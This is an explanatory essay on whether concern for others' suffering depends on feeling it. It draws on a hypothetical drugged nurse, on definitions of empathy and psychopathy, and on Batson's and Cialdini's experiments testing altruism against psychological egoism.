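# Concern for others' suffering and the feeling of concern: can they be separated, and what does sociopathy show?

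## What would it mean to lose the feeling and keep the concern?

Concern for others' suffering is a lasting tendency to treat another's suffering as something to prevent or relieve for the other's sake. In most people it comes with unpleasant feeling. Someone who cares about a sick friend, for example, also feels bad at the bedside. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the caring depends on the feeling, and much of their argument is about psychopathy, which many people call sociopathy. Psychopathic people are reputed to feel little for others and to care little about them. If both are true, they may suggest that caring needs feeling, but "needs" can mean several things. These meanings are easier to distinguish in an imaginary case where only one thing changes.

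For years, a nurse on a burns ward has felt bad whenever a patient cries out as she changes a dressing. One evening she takes a drug that removes this feeling and has no other effect. She still remembers her training, sees and hears as well as before, and knows that burns hurt. When a patient cries out that night, she feels no pang. Does she still care about his pain?

Her own answer isn't worth much, since she might say yes out of loyalty to the person she was last week. What she does over the next month is better evidence:

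- She may or may not notice. A ward at night is full of things to attend to. If she still spots that a man has gone quiet because moving hurts, his pain still draws her attention. If she acts promptly, but only after a colleague points it out, she has lost part of what she had before.
- She may or may not pay a cost. Suppose she stays forty minutes after her shift to get a doctor to change a prescription that is too weak, and the doctor is rude to her about it. Kindness that costs nothing tells an onlooker very little.
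- At four in the morning the patient is too confused to remember anything and nobody else is near. She can start on the dressing at once, or wait twenty minutes for the painkiller to work.
- Someone offers her another drug, just as calming, with the side effect that she would neglect her patients. She knows that she wouldn't feel bad about the neglect, either now or later. A person who minded only her own discomfort would have no reason to turn this down. If the nurse refuses it because the patients would suffer, she is treating their suffering as a reason in its own right.

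None of this is conclusive. A trained nurse can get through a week on habit, and she might wait for the painkiller out of professional pride. The psychologist Batson, in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, also separates caring about another person's welfare from the motive to uphold a moral principle such as fairness. The way to tell such motives apart is to find a situation where they recommend different things. Say the protocol allows the next dose at six, and the man is in agony at four. A nurse who cares only about following the rules waits. A nurse who cares about him rings the doctor. (A nurse whose rule is "relieve suffering wherever you can" would ring too, and there it gets hard to say what the difference between principle and concern amounts to.)

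### What the drug takes away

*Affect* is the general word for felt states that are pleasant or unpleasant, such as the nurse's pang when she hears a cry, her pleasure when a patient sleeps through the night, or her own toothache. Negative affect is the unpleasant kind. The drug removes only the negative affect that other people's pain causes in her.

The word "empathy" is more confusing because writers use it to mean several things. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* describes it as an umbrella term for sharing a feeling, understanding a feeling, and compassion that includes a motive to help. *The anatomy of empathy*, Lockwood's (2016) review of the brain research, distinguishes between these, and the nurse's case shows why the distinction is useful.

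*Affective empathy* is feeling something that matches or echoes what another person feels. Before the drug, the nurse hurts too when she watches the man's dressing come off. Lockwood adds that she has to be aware that the man is the source of her feeling. If she walks onto a tense ward and grows tense without knowing why, Lockwood calls that emotional contagion.

*Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person feels, whether or not you feel anything yourself. The nurse sees a clenched jaw, hears short answers, and concludes that the man is in more pain than he admits. She can do this equally well on or off the drug. The skill is not kind in itself. Batson points out that chess players and negotiators also take the other side's point of view, in order to thwart it. He also distinguishes imagining how another person feels from imagining how you would feel in his place, which he thinks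 is an unreliable route to concern. A nurse who hates being touched when she is in pain may picture herself in the bed and keep her distance from a man who wants a hand to hold.

*Personal distress* is self-focused upset at another's suffering, such as alarm or unease. The nurse's stomach turns and she wants to get out of the room. The man's pain caused this, but she wants relief from her own state. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a widely used questionnaire, measures personal distress with items such as whether respondents tend to "go to pieces" when they see someone who badly needs help in an emergency.

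*Empathic concern* is other-focused emotion for someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness. Batson describes it as feeling *for* a person, whereas affective empathy is feeling *as* the person feels. His example is an unconscious accident victim. A nurse can feel sorry for the victim even if he feels no pain for her to share.

The name "empathic concern" is unfortunate because it refers to a felt state, and concern, as defined above, is not one. The nurse's tenderness comes and goes during a night, but she still has concern for her patients while she is asleep, in the sense that she would get up if the ward called. People can also feel a rush of tenderness for a stranger in a film without any lasting tendency to help people like him. The dispute is about whether the reverse is possible, and someone can have a lasting concern with no tenderness or distress behind it.

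A narrower dispute, over whether sympathy requires sharing the other person's feeling, can be mistaken for this one. The primatologist Frans de Waal puts automatic emotional resonance at the core of all empathy, with sympathy as an outer layer. Batson, replying to him, takes this to mean that nobody can feel for another without first feeling as the other feels, and doubts that it is true. If Batson is right, the nurse could lose the matching pang and keep her tenderness. But tenderness is also a feeling, so this doesn't show whether she could lose both and still be concerned.

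The same confusion affects questionnaires. Researchers commonly use two scales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, empathic concern and personal distress, to measure affective empathy, but as Lockwood points out, the index has no scale for sharing another person's state. The designers of a later instrument, the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, left out items they judged to measure sympathy and kept ones about, for instance, getting emotionally involved in friends' problems. A nurse on the drug might well score the same as before for sympathy on the older questionnaire but several points lower for emotional involvement on the newer one. So to interpret a finding of "low empathy", one needs to know what the researchers asked.

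### Three questions in one

Whether concern and feeling can be separated involves several questions. In *Against Empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz considers separately the various ways in which empathy might be a precondition of moral approval. Passos-Ferreira's reply, *In defense of empathy*, lists five kinds of necessity that Prinz rejects: constitutional, epistemological, developmental, motivational and normative. Both papers are about morality in general. For concern about suffering, three questions matter most.

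On one view, feeling is part of what concern is. Prinz finds a hint of this view in David Hume, who holds that we take pleasure in other people's happiness. On one reading, that pleasure then becomes part of our approval. Similarly, a nurse's concern about a man's pain would consist partly in feeling something about it. If she felt nothing, she would not care about him however well she treated him, and whatever still motivated her would have to be called something else, such as duty or habit. Theories of caring differ on this point, and observing her conduct could not settle it alone.

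In people as they now are, concern may work through feeling. On this view, the pang is a means of caring, because it makes the nurse look towards bed four and keeps her at the task when she is tired. Similarly, a driver at night needs headlamps, although light is no part of what driving is. The drug could therefore ruin the nurse's care of her patients even though feeling is no part of what caring is.

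Suppose a nurse no longer feels a pang when a patient is in pain, but a monitor by the bed beeps instead. If she still does everything she used to do, the pang had been giving her information that a machine can also provide. If she hears the beep and can't be bothered to respond, either the pang had been motivating her or her concern itself has gone, and we can't tell which from her response to the monitor. On Batson's account of helping, seeing that someone is in need and valuing their welfare for its own sake together produce empathic concern, which then produces the motive to help. Without empathic concern, the nurse might still value the patient's welfare but not be moved to help, unless valuing it can motivate her in some other way.

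People might need the feeling in order to start caring about others. Perhaps the nurse first learned that other people matter at the age of four, when she hit her brother and his crying upset her. A child on the drug from birth might learn every rule about hitting but never learn why her brother matters. *From ape empathy to human morality?* reassesses a similar claim, that empathy is a necessary developmental precursor of moral decision making, and calls the relation "diachronic", meaning that it holds across time. Even if concern needs the feeling to develop, it could later continue without it, as children who learn to ride a bicycle with stabilisers can keep riding after a parent removes them.

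Feeling might therefore be needed in one of these ways and not in another. The four-year-old might have needed it to learn concern while the adult no longer does, in which case the drug does the nurse's patients no harm. Or adults might depend on it every day, although someone could in principle have learned to care without it. If feeling is part of what concern is, then nobody can acquire concern or act from it without feeling. But needing feeling to acquire concern or to act from it doesn't make feeling part of what concern is. An adult who loses the feeling, like the nurse, shows something about how concern works once someone has it. A person who has never felt much for others and has never cared about them fits all three ways of needing feeling equally well, so that case alone can't decide between them.

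### Bad feeling or all feeling

The nurse's drug dulls only unpleasant feelings. She still enjoys it when a fever breaks, and she is still fond of the old man by the window. The drug would presumably weaken her tenderness without removing it, because feeling for someone in pain usually hurts a little but can also be pleasant. So if she goes on caring, warmth may be sustaining her concern as distress used to.

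A stronger drug would remove her pleasant feelings as well as her unpleasant ones, including those about her own life, so that neither toothache nor coffee felt good or bad to her. Philosophers use the name Vulcan, after the unemotional people in Star Trek, for an imagined creature that is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses Vulcans to defend the view that a being can have moral status without affective consciousness, that is, without states such as pleasure or suffering. He is asking what we might owe a Vulcan, which is a different question from whether a Vulcan could care about us. But Vulcans are usually described as having moral goals and wanting to help those around them. To describe them this way is to assume that a being can want to help without having pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Anyone who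 thinks feeling is part of concern will reply that a Vulcan's wish to help isn't concern.

If the nurse keeps caring on the narrow drug, she can care without feeling distress at others' pain, but this doesn't show whether she could care without any feeling at all. If she stops caring on the strong drug, that doesn't show that she needed the distress, because she may have stopped wanting much of anything, even food. The informative result would be a nurse who felt nothing good or bad and still sat up with the man in bed four.

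### Psychopathy and the labels around it

Real people who seem to lack the feeling come under several labels. Psychopathy is a construct used in research and forensic work. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) defines it as a pattern of personality that includes manipulation, callous disregard for others' rights, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Antisocial personality disorder is an official psychiatric diagnosis based mostly on conduct. Under the criteria in Zimmerman's *Antisocial Personality Disorder (ASPD)*, an adult needs three of seven signs, plus evidence of conduct disorder (a childhood pattern of violating rules and other people's rights) before the age of 15. Lack of remorse is one of the seven signs, so a person can meet the criteria without it. Most psychopathic people meet these criteria, but they are a minority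 of those who do.

Sociopathy has no agreed definition. Watt and Fritzon, in *What's the difference between a psychopath and a sociopath?*, trace the word to the 1930s and note that clinicians often used it interchangeably with psychopathy. Others use it for antisocial personality disorder. The separate term "acquired sociopathy" refers to antisocial or disinhibited behaviour that follows damage to the front of the brain, as *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* explains in its glossary. For children and adolescents, researchers use the term "callous-unemotional traits", which covers low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. Psychiatrists can add these traits to a diagnosis of conduct disorder under the heading "with limited prosocial emotions". According to Kimonis (2015), the child must show at least two of four features (lack of remorse, callousness,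 indifference to performance and shallow affect) for a year or more, in several relationships or settings. The traits also occur in children with no serious conduct problems, as *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?* points out.

The standard measure of psychopathy in adults is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files, and scores each of twenty items 0, 1 or 2 according to how well it applies, for a total between 0 and 40 (Hare and Neumann, 2009, *Psychopathy*). Researchers usually call a person psychopathic at 30 or above, though some European studies use 25. Hare and Neumann treat psychopathy as a matter of degree, so the cut-off is a convenience.

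Four of the twenty items make up the affective group: lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, callousness or lack of empathy, and failure to accept responsibility. Together they are worth at most 8 points. The other sixteen, which include glibness, lying, impulsiveness and juvenile delinquency, are worth up to 32, so a person could in principle pass the cut-off of 30 while scoring zero on every affective item. Few people will score that way, because the groups of items correlate substantially, but a high total doesn't by itself show that someone feels nothing at another person's pain.

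## Is concern for another's suffering only a wish to end one's own distress?

Suppose the nurse on the burns ward has only ever helped her patients because their cries upset her. Her aim was to end her own distress, and easing their pain was only a means to that. A drug that stopped the distress would therefore take away her reason to help. Asking whether her concern could survive the drug would be pointless, because she was never concerned for her patients.

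*Psychological egoism* is the theory that everyone is like this nurse in one respect: all of a person's ultimate desires are for his or her own good. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants to go to Main Street only because she wants an espresso and believes the best one is there. Not every desire can depend on another in this way, or the chain would never end, so some must be ultimate. Egoists accept that people want their children to be safe and famines to stop, but they claim that every such desire can be traced back to something the person wants for herself.

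That something could be money or fame. *Psychological hedonism* is a narrower theory, on which the only self-interested motives are pleasure and the avoidance of pain (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Psychological Egoism*). *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) quotes the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville, who applied this theory to a person who catches a baby about to drop into a fire. On his account, watching the baby fall would have hurt the rescuer, so in catching it "we only obliged our selves". Mandeville needn't think the rescuer is lying when she says she did it for the baby, because people are often wrong about their own motives.

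Batson and Shaw distinguish the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure from the claim that pleasure is always the goal. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. A runner who trains for a marathon gets sore knees every time, but she doesn't train in order to get them. One popular argument for hedonism makes this mistake, inferring that people were after pleasure because they are pleased when they get what they want.

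### Butler's reply

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, made a more ambitious argument in his sermons of 1726. He said that we get pleasure from eating food but not from swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. On his view, getting a thing pleases us only if we already wanted it. The same should hold for relief. Suppose a surgeon tells a father waiting outside an operating theatre that his daughter will live. The father is overwhelmed with relief, while a man in the next chair, who is waiting for somebody else, hears the same news and feels very little. The father feels relief because he wanted his daughter to live, so it seems that his wanting her to live can't just be a wish for relief.

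In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found a gap in this argument. A desire can come before a pleasure and still be a means to something else. Even if the father's relief depends on his having wanted his daughter to live, he could have wanted it because he foresaw how he would feel if she died. Similarly, someone who gets a pay rise is pleased only because she wanted one, but she wanted it for what it would buy.

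Butler's defender can then ask why the daughter's death would have hurt the father if he didn't already care about her. The hedonist can answer that some things hurt without any prior desire. Toothache does, and so does a baby's crying on an aeroplane, which leads even passengers with no interest in the baby to put in earplugs. Perhaps evolution or upbringing has made a daughter's suffering painful to her father in the same way.

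But parents don't react to their children the way passengers react to noise. Suppose the baby on the plane stops crying because it has lost consciousness. The man in the next row is relieved, but the mother is terrified. She is distressed because she believes something is wrong with the baby, and the noise matters to her mainly as a sign of that. A hedonist can reply that the mother wants to be free of a painful belief. This claim is at least more definite, because beliefs can be false, and a mother who wrongly believes her baby is well can have peace of mind while the baby is in danger.

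(Butler also noticed that revenge is a problem for egoism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a vengeful person wants someone else to be harmed, which is neither a desire for his own good nor a desire for the good of the other person. If so, egoism could be false without anybody being altruistic.)

### A parent, two outcomes and a pill

Suppose a parent has to choose between two outcomes and will forget having chosen. In outcome A, her child is safe, but she will falsely believe that the child is suffering. In outcome B, the child is suffering, but she will falsely believe that all is well. Suffering and distress each range from 0 to 10. The parent puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on the child's suffering and 1 − *w* on her own distress, and she picks the outcome with the lower weighted total.

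| Outcome | Child's suffering | Parent's distress | Cost to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |

She picks A if 10(1 − *w*) is less than 10*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than one half. For a parent with a weight of 0.6, A is a loss of 4 and B is a loss of 6, so she chooses to be miserable and have her child safe. A hedonist has a weight of 0, so he counts A as a loss of 10 and B as no loss, and picks B.

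Most parents would presumably say they'd choose A. But this test is demanding, because it requires the parent to take on as much distress as she spares the child. A parent with a weight of 0.4 fails it, even though she cares a good deal about her child. To find out whether a person has any concern at all, it is better to require a smaller sacrifice.

In the usual situation, the child is suffering and the parent knows it. Her total disutility is 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which is 10 for any *w*. If she takes a pill that removes her distress but leaves the child suffering, it falls to 10*w*. When nothing else can be done, any parent with a weight below 1 is better off with the pill, and a devoted mother might well take a tranquilliser in a hospital waiting room. Wanting relief therefore doesn't show that a parent lacks concern for the child.

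The test is whether she takes the pill *instead of* helping. Suppose she could end the child's suffering, and so her own distress, through effort that counts as a loss of 2 to her. The weighted loss is then 2(1 − *w*) if she helps and 10*w* if she takes the pill, so she helps if *w* is greater than one sixth. The hedonist loses 2 by helping and nothing by taking the pill, so he takes the pill. A parent with a weight of 0.3 would choose B over A (a loss of 3 against 7), but would rather help than take the pill (1.4 against 3). The less effort helping takes, the smaller the weight needed to make it the better option. A person who won't make even a slight effort to help when a painless way of not minding is available has no concern of the kind in question.

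The hedonist has an obvious reply, which Sober and Wilson discuss. The parent chooses while she still knows what B means, and the thought of condemning her child to suffer in exchange for a comfortable delusion is already horrible. Adding a pang *d* for choosing B makes its total distress 10*w* + *d*(1 − *w*). If *w* is 0, that is just *d*, and when *d* is more than 10 the hedonist chooses A to be rid of the pang. The same reply applies to the pill, since most parents would find it sickening even to consider sedating themselves while a child screamed next door.

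The pang lasts for a minute, but the false grief in A might last for thirty years, so a hedonist who added up all his future pains would accept the pang and choose B. For the hedonist's answer to work, either the pang must be enormous or people must be governed by whatever hurts at the moment of choosing. The latter isn't absurd, since people do put off going to the dentist. But the answer may be too flexible, because the hedonist can pick a value of *d* that fits whatever choice a parent makes. If someone proposes a further pill to numb the pang in advance, he can say that the thought of taking *that* pill hurts too. Butler's defender will also ask why the thought hurts a parent who cares only about her own comfort.

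Sober and Wilson concluded that thought experiments like this one can't settle the matter, and turned to evolution. Natural selection could have produced parents who simply want their children to be safe. Or it could have produced hedonistic parents, who want only to feel good and who help because they find it painful to believe that a child is in danger. More can go wrong with the hedonistic parent, because the belief has to cause pain, the pain has to be strong enough, and the parent has to think that helping is the best way to end it. Sober and Wilson therefore expected selection to favour a direct desire for the child's welfare, perhaps with the pain as a back-up. This argument is suggestive, but a process with several steps can be reliable if each step is, as when pain keeps people from walking on a broken leg.

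Experimenters can still test the hedonist's view. If people help only to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can relieve it more easily in other ways.

### Letting people leave

Batson has spent most of his career testing the *empathy-altruism hypothesis* that empathic concern (the sympathetic, other-focused feeling described earlier) produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the welfare of the person in need. He doesn't claim that all helping is like this, and he thinks personal distress produces the sort of motive that Mandeville described. But as May (2011) points out in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, egoism is a claim about every ultimate desire, so it is false if the hypothesis is true.

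In the first experiment of *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (Batson and colleagues, 1981), 44 female students each watched a videotape that they believed was live closed-circuit television. It showed a young woman called Elaine, who was acting, attempting a memory task while seemingly receiving electric shocks at random intervals. She appeared distressed and told the assistant that a horse had once thrown her onto an electric fence. The assistant wondered whether the observer might be willing to change places with her, and the experimenter came in to ask the student.

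Batson's team told some students that they would watch only the first two of Elaine's ten trials, so they could leave if they said no, and told others that they would have to watch all ten. The team also used a questionnaire about values and interests to make Elaine seem either very like the student or very unlike her, on the theory that people feel more empathic concern for someone similar.

If the students only want to stop feeling bad, fewer of them should help when they can leave, however much they feel for Elaine. If empathic concern makes people want Elaine's suffering to end, leaving won't give students who feel that concern what they want, because she will still be getting shocks. In that case, only students who feel little for her should leave.

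A second experiment, with 48 students, addressed the worry that similarity might change more than feelings. Batson's team gave the students a placebo, supposedly for a separate study, and told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive and the rest that it would make them feel uneasy. Students who expected warmth could attribute their tenderness to the pill, and would interpret their remaining emotion as distress at Elaine's situation. Students who expected unease could attribute their distress to the pill, and would interpret their remaining emotion as sympathy.

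| Share who agreed to take Elaine's place | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems like the student | 91% | 82% |
| Student blames warmth on the pill, so takes herself to be distressed | 33% | 75% |
| Student blames unease on the pill, so takes herself to be sympathetic | 83% | 58% |

In both experiments, the only group in which few people helped was the one that showed little apparent sympathy and could easily leave. Each group in the first experiment had only eleven students, so 18 per cent is two people and 91 per cent is ten. Even so, if similarity made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. The corresponding gap in the placebo experiment, four out of twelve against ten out of twelve, would occur about once in fifty-five. The sympathetic students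 in the last row apparently helped less when they couldn't leave (58 per cent), but this is a difference of three people and probably means nothing.

The placebo is also an indirect tool, because it changed how the students interpreted their feelings and may not have changed the feelings themselves. It didn't dull them, as a real drug might.

By 1991 researchers had run more than half a dozen experiments with this design, and Batson and Shaw report that in all of them an easy exit reduced helping only among people who felt more distress than sympathy. So some people do seem to fit Mandeville's description, or at least to be in the frame of mind he described, and they behave differently from the rest. That difference is hard to explain if everyone was seeking relief from their own distress.

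People can still be troubled by what they saw after they leave a room, so the sympathetic students may have taken the shocks to avoid distressing thoughts of Elaine later. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?*, tested this explanation by trying to persuade some participants that they would soon forget about the person in need, and others that they would keep remembering. Participants who felt strong empathic concern helped at a high rate even when they were told they would forget, although they may not have believed this. Stocks, commenting on Batson's essay, adds that people who imagine *themselves* in the victim's position tend to come to share the victim's unpleasant feeling, and that this leads to helping only when they have no easier way to get rid of it.

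These experiments come close to the choice between helping and the pill. But they don't yet rule out the hedonist's explanation that people help to avoid the pang of choosing not to. A student who expects to forget Elaine by dinner time might still feel terrible at the moment she says no.

### Guilt, pride and sadness

If people who feel empathic concern help to avoid feeling guilty, they should be less likely to help when they have a good excuse not to. Batson and colleagues tested this prediction through much of the 1980s by giving people such excuses.

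In one study, students were asked to pledge time to help a young woman in need. The form showed the responses of seven previous people. On some forms five of the seven had agreed, and on others only two had, which made refusing look normal. In another study, students could work on a task that earned them raffle tickets for a $30 prize or on one that reduced the number of shocks someone else would get. Some were told that most people preferred the type of task that earned the tickets (working with numbers, for example, rather than letters), so they could tell themselves they chose it because they liked numbers. In both studies, the excuse reduced helping among students who felt little empathy but not among those who felt a lot.

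In a third study, students could volunteer to take another person's shocks, but only if they passed a qualifying test. Some heard that most people pass it and others that most people fail. A person who merely wants a clear conscience should prefer a hard test, because she can volunteer, not try very hard, and fail without blame. When the test was supposed to be hard, students with little empathy scored worse, but students with a lot of empathy scored better. The students with a lot of empathy seem to have tried harder because qualifying was harder, as someone who wanted to qualify would.

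Batson and Shaw acknowledge that these experiments rest on an assumption. If some people punish themselves for every refusal to help, whatever the excuse, then no experiment of this kind gives them a way to avoid guilt. Batson and Shaw think that few people are like that. A determined hedonist could reply that sympathy makes people like that for a short time. He would then have to explain why a good excuse relieves other people's guilt but not theirs, without saying that they care about the other person.

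In another study that Batson cites, by Mark Sibicky and colleagues, helping would benefit the other person in the short run, but some participants learned that it might do harm later. Among these participants, the ones who felt empathic concern gave less help. This is hard to explain as a simple wish for relief, because a person who wanted to feel better right away would have helped. It is what one would expect from someone who cares how the other person's life goes.

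Batson and colleagues tested whether people help in order to feel good about themselves. They told students that they would be able to save someone from electric shocks, then told half of them that they wouldn't get the chance. Some also learned that, by luck, the other person was no longer going to be shocked. If the students had been looking forward to feeling proud, they should have been disappointed to lose the chance to help. But students with strong empathy felt just as good when the other person was spared by luck as when they had prevented the shocks themselves.

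This matters because some desires are hard to classify as selfish or altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to be *the one* who relieves a friend's suffering, which is partly about the friend and partly about oneself. The students with strong empathy appear to have wanted the suffering relieved, no matter who relieved it. But this result alone is compatible with the hedonist view that people want relief from their own distress, since news that the victim is safe ends the distress no matter who saved her. The escape experiments are needed to answer that view, but they don't test whether people help in order to feel proud, so the case against hedonism depends on both results.

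A subtler suggestion is that people help in order to share the other person's joy when things improve. Batson's team let students choose between hearing a second interview with a person in need and hearing one with somebody else. They told each student that the person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being much better by then. Students hoping for shared joy should be keener to hear from the person as the odds rise, whereas those concerned for the person would probably want to know even if the outlook was bad. Students with strong empathy were keener overall, but their interest didn't rise steadily with the odds. There was a hint of such a rise among students with weak empathy.

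The most contested question was whether people help in order to relieve their own sadness. Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, thought that feeling for a suffering person makes you sad, and that people know from experience that doing a good deed cheers them up. In *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987), he and his colleagues gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Participants who believed this had no reason to help someone just to cheer themselves up. Among participants with strong empathy, they did help less than those who thought their mood could change.

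This is an excellent idea for an experiment, and the result threatened Batson's view. It also comes closer than the escape studies to testing what people do when helping can't improve their own feelings. But Batson and Shaw argue that participants may have helped less because hearing about a mood-fixing drug distracted them from the person in need. A team led by David Schroeder tested the sadness explanation in 1988 and didn't find support for it.

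Both sides then tried a different method, leading some participants to expect a pleasant experience whether or not they helped, so that anyone who wanted only to feel better could just wait for it. Schaller and Cialdini (1988) thought the results favoured sadness relief but admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered supported their explanation, but the number of people who offered any help counted against it at least as strongly. Batson's team ran two studies in 1989. In one, participants could take electric shocks in another student's place, and in the other they could give time to a young woman who was bringing up her brother and sister after their parents had died. Empathy was still associated with more help when participants expected to cheer up anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that the sadness explanation is probably wrong, though they acknowledge that they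 may be mistaken.

Cialdini later raised a fair and more general objection. Batson's team had ruled out social disapproval in one set of experiments, guilt in another and sadness in a third, but no experiment tested altruism against all the selfish motives at once. People might have been avoiding guilt in the experiments about sadness and relieving sadness in the experiments about guilt. Batson accepts a related point, which he calls the "open set" problem. Nobody can be sure of having thought of every alternative, so the conclusion has to stay provisional. Still, the egoistic explanation now relies on a good deal of coincidence, because whenever the experimenters control for one selfish motive, a different one has to produce the results expected from altruism.

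### Helping someone who feels like part of oneself

The most interesting challenge came when Cialdini questioned the distinction between self and other, after dropping his earlier explanation that people help to relieve their own sadness. If a mother sees herself in her daughter, she may in a sense be helping herself when she helps her daughter.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), call this sense of overlap "oneness". They measured it by showing people seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, and asking which pair best fitted the relationship. They also asked how far people would use the word "we" to describe it. In their first study, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. The students then chose how much they would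 do to help, from nothing, through giving the person an apartment guide, to letting the person move in rent-free.

Students who reported more empathic concern offered more help, even after the researchers allowed for distress and sadness. On its own, this result would support Batson's view. But when the researchers added oneness to the analysis, empathic concern no longer predicted helping. Oneness accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in helping that nothing else explained, and empathic concern for about a third of one per cent. The researchers found the same pattern in two further studies, one about a person who needs to find a telephone and the other about a person who dies and leaves two children homeless. The pattern also held when they looked only at near strangers.

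If this is right, the sympathetic feeling is a sign that someone is close to you, and the closeness, not the feeling, makes you help. But there are several reasons to be careful about this conclusion.

The students in these studies only ticked a box to say what they would do, and they could say they'd take in a sister without having to do it. Batson's students believed that they were about to get electric shocks. Cialdini and colleagues correctly reply that their method reproduces Batson's earlier findings, but it may do so for a different reason, since people have firm ideas about what one owes a sister and will report those ideas when asked. The word "we" and the overlapping circles are good measures of the kind of relationship that carries such obligations.

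The case of the homeless children is odd because the students answered the questions about oneness while thinking of the dead parent, but the help went to the children. Feeling at one with a friend who has died might well make someone want to look after the friend's children, but this looks much more like loyalty or love than like helping oneself.

Oneness could explain *whom* people care about without showing that they care about themselves. Cialdini and colleagues don't think people confuse their own bodies or situations with anybody else's. They call the motive "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic, because they think the contrast between selfish and selfless breaks down when the self spreads over two people. They may be right, but the father outside the operating theatre can feel that his daughter is part of him and still know which of them is being operated on. He wants the surgeon to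 treat her. If his concern were for himself, in any sense that supported Mandeville's view, giving him a sedative would be at least a partial substitute for treating her.

Batson doubted even before these studies that people merge with others outside mystical states. In the same journal issue as Cialdini's studies of oneness, he and his colleagues published experiments in which the person in need was a student at either the participants' own university or a rival one. Empathy increased helping in both cases, and measures of merging didn't account for the increase. In a 2005 study that he describes in his essay, women read about a volunteer who was helping "Kayla" recover from a bad injury. Kayla was a fellow student, a three-year-old child, a grown dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves, but on a scale from 1 to 7 they reported empathic concern of 4.25 for the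 student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Merging seems unlikely to explain this difference. Batson takes the result to suggest that sympathy for strangers grows out of parents' feelings for their young. But the study measured only what the women felt, not whether they would have helped.

### Where this leaves relief

Experimenters often vary empathy by asking some people to imagine how the person in need feels and others to stay objective. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of many such experiments, and its findings raise doubts about this method. Compared with giving no instructions, asking people to stay objective reduced their empathic concern, but asking them to imagine the other person's feelings did not reliably increase it. So people in the "high empathy" groups were probably reacting as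 they normally would, while those in the "low empathy" groups were holding back. If anything, this suggests that most people feel sympathy when they come across suffering, unless they are told to suppress it, so it doesn't strengthen the case for egoism. But it does make the low-empathy groups a poor model of someone who lacks the feeling.

Another version of egoism concerns where desires come from. A boy might first share his toys because his parents praise him for it, and at forty want other people to be well off without thinking of any reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz (2019) say that a desire learned through reward has an egoistic "taint", but still count it as a "non-classical" kind of altruism. Batson also allows that people can begin by valuing someone as a means and end up valuing that person for his own sake. Concern, in the sense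 used here, depends on what a person wants now, so the man has it if he would still help after the praise stopped.

The evidence counts against the simple relief theory. If people helped only to stop feeling bad, those with the most sympathy should have left when leaving was easy, but they mostly stayed. A hedonist can always explain this by a pang felt at the moment of choosing, but he has to keep changing his account of the pang to fit each new result. Some helping is surely done for relief. People also anticipate their sympathy. Batson mentions work by Laura Shaw and colleagues on people who avoid situations that would arouse it, and he compares this to crossing the street to avoid a homeless person. Someone who crosses the street doesn't want to start caring, perhaps because he suspects that he would then have to do something.

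However, all of this is about what people with empathic concern are *trying to do*. Empathic concern is a felt state, and Batson and Shaw say it is usually unpleasant. The sympathetic students in the escape experiments had that feeling when they agreed to take the shocks. They weren't trying to get rid of it, but it may still have moved them to agree. Similarly, someone who runs out of a burning house because she is afraid is trying to get away from the fire, not from her fear, but without the fear she might have stayed inside.

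Batson's theory leaves open whether people need the emotion to help. He regards valuing another person's welfare as a potential motive in itself. In his account, the emotion informs you of how that person is doing and amplifies the motive. A nurse who valued her patients and had a good monitor could do without the emotion if it only informed her, but not if her motive were too weak to make her act until it was amplified. An experimenter testing this would have to remove the feeling without changing how much people valued the person in need. The first experiment with Elaine may not have done so, because the students who felt little for her had also read that she was nothing like them, and may not have valued her much to begin with.

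## Is feeling part of what caring is?

Some philosophers would say that no experimenter could remove people's feeling for someone and leave them valuing him as before, because valuing a person partly consists in being ready to feel things on his account. Their view supports a short argument:

1. To care about someone is, in part, to be disposed to have emotions on that person's account, such as fear when he is in danger, sadness when he is hurt and relief when he recovers.
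2. An agent without affect has no such dispositions.
3. So an agent without affect can't care about anyone.

A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard, and a mother can be disposed to fear for her son while thinking about her tax return. So the argument allows that people can care without feeling anything at a given moment.

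Defining concern as a lasting tendency rather than a felt state doesn't settle whether feeling is part of it. Water can be defined as the stuff that fills rivers and falls as rain, without mentioning hydrogen, and it still contains hydrogen. Concern may likewise turn out to include emotions that its definition doesn't mention.

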